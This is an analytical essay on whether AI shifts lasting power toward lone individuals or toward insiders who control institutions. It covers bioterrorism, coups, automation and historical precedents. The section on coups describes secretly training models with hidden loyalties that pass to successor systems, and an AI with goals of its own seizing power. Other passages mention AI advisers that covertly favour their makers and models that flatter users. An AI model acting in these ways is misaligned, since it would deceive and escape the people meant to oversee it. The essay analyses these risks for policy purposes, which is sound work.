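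The danger depends on how likely each capable person is to act. Suppose the number of people with both the skill and the willingness to attack stays at eight. The chance of a decade without an attack is only about 2% if each has a 1 in 20 chance of attacking in any given year, but about 92% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Even one attack may therefore be unlikely, although the motive "only has to materialize once", as Amodei writes. The lack of such attacks in the past doesn't settle how likely they are in the future, because there may have been nobody with both the skill and the willingness.

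AI agents could weaken the objection's point about patience. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith explains why AI-assisted bioterrorism is his top doomsday worry. In 2023, he had argued that language models would not destroy humanity, partly because they could only talk to people. He had not foreseen that they would write and run software by themselves. He now worries that a terrorist could hand nearly all the work to an AI system, so the terrorist's own discipline would hardly matter. Smith doesn't know whether this is possible, and his scenario assumes highly automated laboratories and an AI system whose safeguards the attacker has removed.

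### Why the power might last

People who expect this power to last argue that knowledge is easy to copy and hard to destroy. Joy contrasts ideas, which anyone can copy, with uranium, which somebody has to mine and refine. Wittes thinks too many people understand genetic engineering for the public ever to forget it. Open-weight models may make skill just as easy to copy and hard to destroy, because a person who has downloaded a capable model keeps something closer to a tutor than a textbook.

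More powerful institutions don't by themselves take away small groups' power to destroy, even though the temporary-advantage claim expects them to end individuals' leverage. An attacker has no customers to lose to a better-equipped company, and a government with 200,000 AI workers is no safer from a plague unless some of them produce a defence that works.

For a similar reason, Amodei associates destruction with small actors and the seizure of power with large ones. Seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, whereas even weak actors can destroy things that are hard to defend, and small actors are likely to be the most numerous threats.

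In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers an easy means of destruction, and ends when protection becomes affordable or civilisation loses the technology needed to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world remains vulnerable permanently. Even then, it could avoid catastrophe by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, for example through much more effective policing. Bostrom sees less promise in trying to halt technology or change people's motives.

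So the power to destroy could also prove temporary, and the period might then look much like the one that supporters of the temporary-advantage claim describe. It would end for different reasons, however. Better vaccines or more effective policing might make an epidemic less deadly, while full use of AI by banks and ministries would not.

Pringle is more hopeful about defence in general, arguing from history that no technical or tactical innovation lasts forever against a cunning, adaptive opponent. This may well be true of attackers' innovations too, but it leaves open how many people would die before defenders adapted. Amodei expects that a biological attack would do much of its damage before defenders responded, unless they responded extremely fast.

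## The case that AI strengthens those who already control institutions

Unlike a lone person releasing a disease, a ruler depends on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Ball wrote on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team in August 2026 that he worried machines could replace these people, and this worry is the core of the case that AI favours insiders. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that rulers have only public opinion to support them. That may stop being true if a state can also draw its revenue from data centres instead of people's work.

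Outsiders can buy AI too, but they don't have an army to automate or the power to tax a data centre. A president who has both could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The president would then need to persuade fewer people, and so would become more powerful even if the state became no stronger.

Ball thinks people could lose their influence in this way even while they continue to vote. Like the founders of the United States, he wants several centres of power strong enough to check one another. He doesn't think power should be spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people would also be badly balanced.

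### Why states look after their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. A government that wants revenue has a reason to educate its workers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. It can't treat those forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse an order, and an automated police force would remove both of these limits on the state.

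Many oil states neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. This is some evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect something similar wherever states and companies earn most of their money from AI. Schools and salaries would no longer bring in more money than they cost, so powerful organisations would have less reason to provide them.

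Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, roughly estimates in an interview with 80,000 Hours that oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only healthy democracy among them. Its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which may have protected it, but so may its much lower dependence on oil. These cases can't show which explanation is right, because Norway differs from the others in both respects. Today's democracies have a good chance of surviving automation if strong institutions are enough, but a worse one if the share of revenue matters more, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

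Hadshar's interviewer objects that pensioners and unemployed people keep the vote in rich democracies even though they produce little. She agrees that both values and economic usefulness protect people, but points out that only a minority of the world's population lives in a democracy. The treatment of pensioners is also weak evidence, since most voters have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when almost none of them will ever work.

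### When money can buy talent

People who start without money or connections have usually gained power through exceptional talent. Drago and Laine argue, as Laine first did in December 2024, that AI will close this route. At present, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because talent is hard to buy. It is rare, people who lack it can't easily recognise it, and the most gifted people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more.

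If an AI system had the ability of a star researcher, anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of it and choose what they worked on. Suppose, for illustration, that a gifted founder has a 20% chance of building a successful product and an ordinary hired team has a 1% chance. An investor who pays for ten ordinary teams has about a 10% chance of at least one success, half the founder's chance. If an AI founder also had a 20% chance and cost $1 million to run, the investor could make ten attempts for $10 million and have an 89% chance of at least one success.

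That calculation assumes the ten attempts are independent, but ten copies of one model may well make the same mistake. The more their failures overlap, the less the investor gains by paying for extra attempts. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the investor's chance would be 20%, the same as the human founder's.

Drago and Laine write that AI has already made it easier to found a company and has made small teams much more effective. They expect outsiders to lose out later, when investors can run hundreds of AI-led startups without looking for human founders. They therefore largely agree with the temporary-advantage claim as it applies to the power to build.

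However, junior jobs, an ordinary way for outsiders to become insiders, may disappear sooner. Many people who now control an institution's resources began in one. Drago and Laine expect large firms to stop recruiting junior staff first, then to replace the managers above them, and finally to keep only a few top executives, a process they call "pyramid replacement". Outsiders may lose this route in the same years that AI lets them build more on their own.

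### Taxes, startups and new fortunes

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Laine's original essay with eight reasons for doubt. Several concern a distant future in which rich people divide their fortunes among thousands of children or leave for other stars. More immediately, Alexander considers it fairly likely that governments will intervene. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today might change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed billionaires.

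Whether a tax is high enough depends on two rates, r, the yearly return on capital after tax, and g, the yearly growth of the economy. If the owners reinvest everything, a fortune's size relative to the economy after t years is

relative size = starting size × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

A fortune worth 1% of a country's yearly output would be worth about 2.6% of yearly output after 50 years if it earned a 5% annual return and the economy grew 3% a year. If a tax cut the return to 1%, the fortune would fall to less than 0.4% of yearly output.

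In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely as the most patient and sophisticated investors pull ahead, and they see no obvious solution. Drago and Laine add that, according to the history book *The Great Leveler*, large falls in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

Taxes also require a government that wants to collect them, and Ball fears automation might remove that desire. Alexander's answer is to keep the government democratic. He would like officials to check whether developers train their AI models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. Requiring models to obey the government in such conflicts would help protect the state from AI companies, but it would also make the models more obedient to whoever runs the state.

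Another objection is that rich incumbents often lose to startups. Alexander mentions that IBM didn't get rich from the computer revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet revolution. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money and data than OpenAI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who share Laine's view can answer that incumbents lose because they hire badly and move slowly, and that AI could fix both problems. A large software company could have AI agents watch for startups that begin to earn money, then copy their products within days.

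OpenAI had a large budget of its own when it beat Google. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon approach $1 billion, so even famous founders need very rich backers. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, points out that competition may move profits from AI companies to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but that owners of capital collect them in every case. The record of startups is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's richest companies will stay on top, but a much weaker reason to expect that people without capital will replace them.

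### How a few insiders could seize power

Large projects have always given many people the chance to object. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours. A coup needs fewer active supporters, but most of the army still has to accept it. Political scientists often model coups as coordination games, in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do in order to end up on the winning side. A single battalion has sometimes taken over a country by convincing everyone else that it had already won.

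*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how AI could remove the need for such cooperation. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey the leader personally instead of the law. The systems would look like an ordinary part of the chain of command until the leader cancelled an election and they helped enforce the decision.

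The head of an AI company has no army, but might be able to secretly make the company's models loyal to themselves. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, those models could pass the loyalty on, and governments might eventually buy models that have it. This is more dangerous if only a few people can use the best models, because nobody else may have a tool good enough to find the hidden loyalty. They would also have a far more capable workforce than anyone else for planning and persuasion.

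An outsider can't do most of this. Changing the loyalties of an army's AI systems requires either some authority over their training or the ability to break into them. Hadshar's profile includes hacking as a possible route to a coup, but the attacker in that scenario is a company or country with a strong lead in offensive hacking.

One reason for doubt is that armies adopt new technology slowly, which would give people time to notice a problem. But Hadshar says in the 80,000 Hours interview that this slowness worries her. An army with little practice at checking AI systems might suddenly rush to buy them because a rival had. If only one company made good enough systems, the army might also need that company's own models to inspect them.

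Drago and Laine are less sure whether AI armies would make a coup more or less likely. Fewer people would have to agree before an army acted, which favours a plotter. But programmers could also build limits into the software on who may give which orders, and software may be harder to subvert than a general.

The plotters also have to trust their AI. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out, people who use AI to seize a country can't easily rely on humans to control it, so an AI system with goals of its own could take power from them. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes reckless ones more dangerous to everyone.

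### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar gives somewhat less weight than Davidson to sudden seizures of power, and somewhat more to wealth and to the public's understanding of events. She describes a United States in which elections continue, but party officials choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems that technology companies run. Almost nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. People get richer and have little reason to complain, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

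In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a country begins with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would take about 25 years to reach 99% of the total. A company that began with 1% and grew at the same rate would need almost 40 years, and it would have to keep its lead throughout while rivals tried to copy its technology and governments tried to tax it or break it up. If the company's output doubled every year, it would need only about 14 years, which is why Hadshar thinks this outcome depends on a very rapid and largely exclusive improvement in AI.

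People would normally resist losing their influence, so Hadshar also worries about what might stop them from noticing the loss. Events could move too fast to follow, companies could keep their best systems secret, and people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. This is the least studied part of her argument, and she doesn't know how strong these effects would be.

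None of these scenarios requires anyone to plan the final result, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which nobody even seeks power. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to a faster competitor, and a state that keeps human officials worries about falling behind a rival that automates. Each decision to automate makes sense by itself, but together they leave people with less to do, and so with less ability to strike, bargain or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of national income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A steep and lasting fall would be an early sign that this process had begun.

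*Gradual Disempowerment*, however, partly conflicts with the idea that AI favours people who control institutions. The competition that pushes managers to replace workers with AI can also push shareholders to replace the managers. Drago and Laine think the boards of some firms may eventually prefer to have no human employees, not even a chief executive. Insiders would then have an advantage only until AI systems could run institutions better than they do. Owners might keep their wealth for longer, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could come to make most decisions about how to use it.

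### How a short lead could last

Under the temporary-advantage claim, individuals' leverage will fall again, but what they do with it may last much longer. An advantage is locked in when the people who lack it can no longer undo it. Dictators have rarely achieved this, because they die, their enemies invade, or their subjects stop working. Hadshar explains in her 80,000 Hours profile how AI could weaken all three limits. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values. If one power ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. And if machines did the work and the fighting, strikes would be ineffective and uprisings would have little force.

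The length of a lead in AI is a poor guide to how much it matters. If the executives of an AI company are two years ahead of everyone else and use the time only to sell better software, their lead may leave nothing behind except some money. But if they use it to take control of an army, it no longer matters that other companies catch up in the third year.

Outsiders are much less likely than insiders to turn a temporary advantage into lasting power. A programmer who writes a popular app while individuals have high leverage can't stop a large company from copying it later. To keep power over other people, the programmer would have to use the advantage to gain something that lasts, such as a large company or a political office, and would then be an insider. Cortés and Pizarro similarly turned brief military advantages into centuries of Spanish rule. An outsider could still do permanent harm,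 for example by starting a plague, but that wouldn't give anyone the power to rule.

Most of the risk of a permanent takeover probably comes from insiders, even though outsiders far outnumber them. Suppose 100 people each lead a government, army or AI company that could attempt a takeover, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%. A million skilled outsiders would create the same danger if each had a 1 in 10 million chance, but even that seems high to me for someone who starts without soldiers, officials or privileged access to AI.

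### Rivals and laws

The best reason to doubt that any powerful person will gain lasting control is that they have powerful rivals. Alexander suggests that several AI companies might hold one another in a stalemate, preventing anyone from assembling a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. If five companies were equally strong, one would have to become more than four times as strong to outmatch the other four combined, and a lead of a few months might not be enough for that. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes among the possible outcomes of AGI that competitors soon catch up, the practical effects arrive slowly and existing governments cope. Hadshar also accepts that AI's abilities in research or persuasion might have a low ceiling, which would make a runaway lead unlikely.

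Rivals would also have good reason to act early, because presidents, judges, billionaires and generals all stand to lose if somebody else takes all the power, and most already have the means to resist. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time of her interview, she would expect power to become no more concentrated than it has been at times in the past.

However, rivalry protects the rivals better than it protects everyone else. Five companies that keep one another in check can all stop hiring people, and the EuroSafeAI essay argues that automation shifts power away from workers even when no single company or country leads. Foreign states may not protect people either. North Korea's rulers have had powerful enemies for more than 70 years, but those enemies haven't freed its people. Competition can even make ordinary people lose influence faster, because a state that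 fears its rivals has a strong reason to automate its army quickly.

Laws could protect people more directly. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and the EuroSafeAI essay attributes this to broad agreement on who the legitimate government is, to professional norms, and to the number of officials who can block a decision. But these safeguards all work because a plotter needs many people to cooperate. In the interview that Qureshi introduces, Hadshar says that checks and balances developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed, and that it isn't clear they would restrain somebody with a vast and very fast AI workforce.

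Governments could adapt the rules before that happens. They could require several people to approve any major action by a military AI system, have AI systems trained to follow the law even when their operator tells them to break it, and let outside auditors check for hidden loyalties. Who enforces these rules also matters. Hadshar warns that giving the government more control over AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but could make it easier for a president, and restricting the best models to a few trusted users creates a similar problem.

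## The case that individual power changes slowly

Governments would have much longer to write such rules if AI changed society over decades instead of years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted this slower pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect it to spread about as gradually as earlier inventions of that importance. If they are right, neither a hobbyist with an AI subscription nor the head of an AI company will suddenly become much more powerful.

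### Why better models don't bring immediate power

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. The last and slowest stage is adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Narayanan illustrated adaptation with the example of electricity in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the old gears and belts, and this didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software.

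He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. A 30-day project would still take 21 days if AI made the coding ten times faster.

Someone working alone may gain more. A person who writes a program for their own use has no customer to consult, so coding might be 90% of the job, and the same AI would cut a 30-day project to less than six days. Slow adaptation by firms is therefore compatible with the temporary-advantage claim, which depends on it. But the person's gain shrinks if they try to sell the program, because they then have to consult customers, do more testing and take responsibility for the product. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests a long, mild advantage for individuals more than a short, dramatic one.

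They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery" concept of intelligence has led people to confuse the two. A treatment designed by a brilliant system would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, and the system controls only what people connect it to. Similarly, a chief executive whose models are a year ahead of everyone else's can't use them to control an army that hasn't installed them.

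That gives people time to object, but they have to use it. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, and says preventing it will require policy and politics. His forecast that humans will stay in control is therefore partly a recommendation, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a reason to fear people won't follow it.

### What changed in 2026

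Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main argument but clarified its limits. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. By July 2026, Narayanan considered it achievable in the lab. He now defends the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, though he doubts that it would transform the economy quickly.

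Their other clarification matters more for individuals. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal, and accepted their account of the economy but not of the dangers. They replied in May, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that they had never argued that slow diffusion would limit misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, whether misuse does great damage depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

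Narayanan and Kapoor even describe an earlier period of outsized individual power, when the internet was young and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defences then improved, but the two think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. So they accept something close to the temporary-advantage claim for computer attacks, though they reject the prediction of sudden economic change.

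The usage data they cite is also better evidence about builders than about attackers. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day, according to their September 2025 guide. In November 2026, Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* still found people adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But a minority can adopt AI quickly even when average adoption is slow, and a few people can do a great deal of harm.

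Unreliable AI also holds back firms more than some attackers. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten is nearly useless for running a payroll, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This works only if failed attempts take little time or money and nobody notices them, which is often not the case outside computing.

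### The skill that instructions leave out

Physical weapons pose a different obstacle because building them takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Someone can read every biology textbook and still be unable to handle liquids precisely or work out why an experiment failed.

The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied this idea to weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing partly on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that much of the necessary skill belongs to teams whose members learn by working side by side, so a programme can lose it when people leave. Bad management can also prevent a team from developing it, for example when secrecy stops colleagues from comparing mistakes. On this account, a group that obtains the documents, money and equipment may still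 fail.

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual test case. The cult had great wealth, trained scientists, thousands of members and about five years to work, far more than a small group could expect. It attempted several biological attacks, including in Tokyo in 1993, but they are not known to have killed anyone. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994.

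In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). Releasing it as originally planned could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that "they didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how".

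Many of the failures were organisational. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, gave important jobs to loyal followers whose expertise didn't always match the work. People who feared his displeasure had little reason to report bad results, and secrecy kept them from asking outside experts. Asahara also ordered the subway attack at short notice because he expected a police raid, so his chemists had to rush.

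The case supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view more strongly for biology than for chemistry. With more time, the cult might have killed more people in Tokyo, since the death toll was low partly because the cult acted in haste. A single failure also can't show how often similar groups would fail. Steph Batalis, a researcher quoted in Transformer, says history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

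### Why violent groups prefer familiar weapons

Most violent groups have never tried anything as ambitious. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and bombs are dependable and accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Most groups also have supporters they don't want to kill or alienate, so an uncontrollable epidemic is unattractive to them.

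Past warnings about new technology have often been wrong. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, recall that President Obama warned in 2009 of terror attacks by computer. They know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, though terrorists did find new uses for knives and vehicles in that time.

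Communication is different, because terrorists need an audience. Glazzard and colleagues describe terrorists as early adopters of newspapers, television and social media. But Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaeda still preferred web forums to social media. Three years later it was adopting social media in earnest. Militant groups took up AI with hardly any delay, at least for propaganda. Fortune (2025) reports that they began using it as soon as tools like ChatGPT became widely accessible.

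Even a three-year delay would be short compared with the decades Narayanan expects organisations to need. Fishman says terrorists tend to adopt technology later than American college students but sooner than large government bureaucracies. Potential victims may depend on those bureaucracies for protection, so attackers who adopt a technology late can still be using it before the defenders are.

Fishman expects attacks using AI, probably with drones, within the next few years. He discloses a commercial interest in the subject, since his company sells safety services to AI developers. He also says terrorists might move faster than armies because they care less about hitting the wrong target and can therefore use cheaper, less accurate systems.

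Loners may not be as conservative as organisations. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. A loner also needs nobody's permission to try a new tool.

### How much of the missing skill AI can supply

Some tacit knowledge may be experience that nobody has collected in one place. In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced a test of practical virology troubleshooting, designed to require hands-on knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice. An AI system can hold those facts and coach a user through one error after another.

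Coaching from AI doesn't give the user manual skill, though. In a trial of mid-2025 models published in early 2026, novices with AI did not do significantly better at laboratory work than novices with only the internet. Robotic laboratories could eventually do more of the manual work, but Transformer reported in early 2026 that tasks such as making proteins were still too complex to automate fully.

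An AI adviser might have helped Aum's scientists with planning, and fear of Asahara wouldn't have affected its advice, but it might have flattered them. Tests by Google and Anthropic found that models tended to confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement, while helping experts work faster. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about skilled attackers than about novices.

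A bombing in Delhi that killed 11 people in November 2025 is a possible example of AI giving attackers modest help. Indian investigators allege that the attackers' cell, which they link to al-Qaeda, used YouTube and ChatGPT to research explosives. Asia Times reports that an engineer did this research. If they are right, a group with some skill used AI to prepare a familiar kind of attack, much as Byman and Subrahmanian would expect. Nobody has shown that the attack would have failed without AI.

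Most of these obstacles don't apply to software. An agent that writes and runs code needs no laboratory, and its user doesn't have to learn the skill. The tacit-knowledge argument therefore gives little reason to expect lone hackers to gain power slowly.

### Evidence that could prove the view wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that are more precise than "slow", which could mean any number of decades. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

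Their argument and the research on weapons together suggest further tests for each kind of power:

| Kind of power | What the slow view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To build | Small teams take business from large firms gradually, over a decade or more | Tiny firms take a large share of several established markets within three years |
| To harm physically | Attackers use AI mainly to prepare familiar kinds of attack | Untrained people carry out an attack that used to require a team of specialists |
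| To rule | A lead in AI brings power only as armies, officials and firms adopt the systems | A company or ruler takes control soon after a breakthrough, before others have adopted it |

Computer attacks aren't in the table because Narayanan and Kapoor's view is consistent with a rapid rise in them. Their view would be much weaker if lone attackers kept doing severe damage for many years after defenders had equally good tools and had invested in using them.

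The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence for the slow view than it seems. Suppose someone initially thinks the slow view and a fast view are equally likely. If the slow view implies a 2% yearly chance of a mass killing by AI-assisted novices and the fast view implies 30%, five years without such an attack would move the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of the slow view. But a supporter of the fast view might agree with Amodei that few capable people would choose to attack, and put the yearly chance at only 5%. The same five years would then move the odds to just 1.2 to 1. Trials of what novices can do with AI avoid this problem because they measure ability whether or not anyone chooses to attack.

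## How earlier technologies shifted power to small actors and back

OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago, so it is too early to see whether the leverage it gives individuals will fade. Older technologies have longer records, so the table gives rough dates for several that helped people without an institution behind them. It lists two end dates where it is hard to choose one.

| Technology | Start | What small actors gained | What ended or reduced it | Length |
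|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pamphlets in Germany | 1517 | A mass audience for critics of the Church | Princes and cities took over the reform, and pamphlet output fell in 1525 | About 8 years |
| Dynamite | About 1880 | Powerful bombs that one person could carry | Legal unions, better policing, later dictatorships | 34 years to 1914, or 54 to 1934 |
| Independent telephone companies in the US | 1894 | Half the national market | Takeovers by the Bell System | About 27 years |
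| Amateur radio in the US | About 1906 | Free use of the airwaves | Licensing acts of 1912 and 1927 | 6 or 21 years |
| Social media in Egypt | 2011 | Fast, cheap organisation of protests | A coup in 2013, then censorship and surveillance | 2 to 7 years |
| AK-47 rifle | 1950s | Firepower close to a soldier's | Nothing so far | About 70 years |

### Luther and the printers

Germans had been printing with movable type for more than 60 years when Martin Luther, a professor at the new university of Wittenberg, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517. Luther had no army and little money, but printers wanted to sell his work. *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (Edwards, 1994) points out that printers had to make a profit and copyright didn't exist yet. Any printer who expected a pamphlet to sell could reprint it. Christianity Today's *Without printing, would there have been a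 Protestant Reformation?* counts 370 editions of 30 of his pamphlets between March 1517 and the summer of 1520, or 370,000 copies if each edition had 1,000.

According to Edwards, German-speaking presses printed more German works by Luther between 1518 and 1525 than by the 17 other major reformers combined. Over his lifetime, Luther outpublished all his Catholic opponents in German by nearly five to one. The emperor Charles V banned his works in May 1521, but that September the Catholic theologian Johann Cochlaeus was still complaining that nearly all printers were secret Lutherans.

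Print output stayed high until 1525 and then fell sharply, according to the University of Oregon's *The Media Revolution and Reformation*. In the same year, German princes crushed the Peasants' War, a rebellion that drew on the reformers' ideas. Printers issued at least two dozen editions of the peasants' demands, but this publicity didn't protect them from cavalry and cannon. Luther himself had survived the emperor's ban because his own prince hid him in a castle. In the following decades, sympathetic rulers organised Protestant churches in their territories and enforced the new rules. So Luther's extraordinary influence on public debate lasted about eight years, while the churches that princes built on that influence still exist.

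Historians disagree about how much of Luther's influence the press explains, because most Germans couldn't read. Edwards answers that pamphlets reached an influential minority, who passed the message on in sermons and conversation. That is plausible, but it means Luther still needed many volunteers to spread his ideas by word of mouth.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a tool for engineers, and almost anyone could buy it. It cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon, according to Cronin (2020) in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. The Fenians, Irish nationalists who had used gunpowder in London in 1867, switched to dynamite for a campaign from 1881 to 1885, according to the magazine Overland. Anarchists also adopted dynamite, and people wrote about its power in apocalyptic terms.

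Anarchist attacks killed few people relative to the fear they caused. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five a year, including victims of guns and daggers. Russia had about 4,000 political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone, but its state had partly collapsed after the revolution of 1905. Anarchists or former anarchists also assassinated seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers between 1894 and 1912. Daggers and pistols often worked better than dynamite, so these assassinations probably owed more to poor protection of rulers than to the new explosive.

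It is unclear how much explosives laws helped to stop the attacks. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, says regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate. The dates in Jensen's history don't fit this very well. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed their laws between 1883 and 1886, but the 1890s were much more violent than the 1880s. Britain mostly escaped anarchist attacks in the 1890s, but Jensen attributes this to its popular leaders, large unions and better police.

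Police forces were at first poorly prepared to track anarchists. Most countries didn't require passports, and few police forces took fingerprints. After an Italian from Paterson, New Jersey, assassinated King Umberto of Italy in 1900, Paterson's police chief, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that the town had no anarchists, although it was one of the largest anarchist centres in the United States. Governments had begun to cooperate at a secret conference in Rome in 1898, where police officials agreed to exchange more information and promoted a standard way of describing faces. Ten countries signed a further agreement in St Petersburg in 1904.

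Italy also sent police abroad to recruit informers, with mixed results. In 1906, officers found three bombs near a railway line the king was due to use. But in 1902, an informer whom the Italian police in London had just dismissed used their money to buy a revolver, travelled to Brussels and fired three shots at the king of Belgium.

Jensen concludes that policing helped but was not the main reason for the decline, and compares Italy with Spain. After 1900, the Italian politician Giovanni Giolitti tolerated unions and strikes, refused to pass special laws against anarchists, and kept would-be assassins out of the newspapers as far as he could. Anarchist violence almost disappeared from Italian politics until the First World War. Spain passed special laws and tortured prisoners, and the violence continued. Spain was also poorer and had weaker unions, so we can't tell from the comparison how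 much Giolitti's choices mattered. But it suggests that discontented people stopped throwing bombs when they could act on their anger through unions and strikes.

Anarchist attacks resumed after the First World War. A bomb on Wall Street killed 33 people in 1920, and one in a Milan theatre killed 21 in 1921. The attacks faded after the mid-1920s as prosperity returned and dictators in Italy, Spain and Russia crushed the anarchists. People could still make bombs, but fewer wanted to, and the police got better at finding those who did.

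### Why cheap, mature tools matter most

Cronin, a professor of international security, develops a general theory from such cases in *Power to the People* (2019). She distinguishes closed periods of innovation, in which governments and their contractors control expensive technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar, from open periods, in which companies sell new technologies to everybody. Hobbyists and criminals can then experiment with the same products as engineers, and they find uses the inventors never considered.

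Hammes lists ten features that Cronin says attract violent groups to a technology. It should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide, effective and useful in many situations. It should also work well with other new technologies, have symbolic force and lend itself to unexpected uses. Dynamite had nearly all of these features. A nuclear weapon is far more effective but lacks most of the other features.

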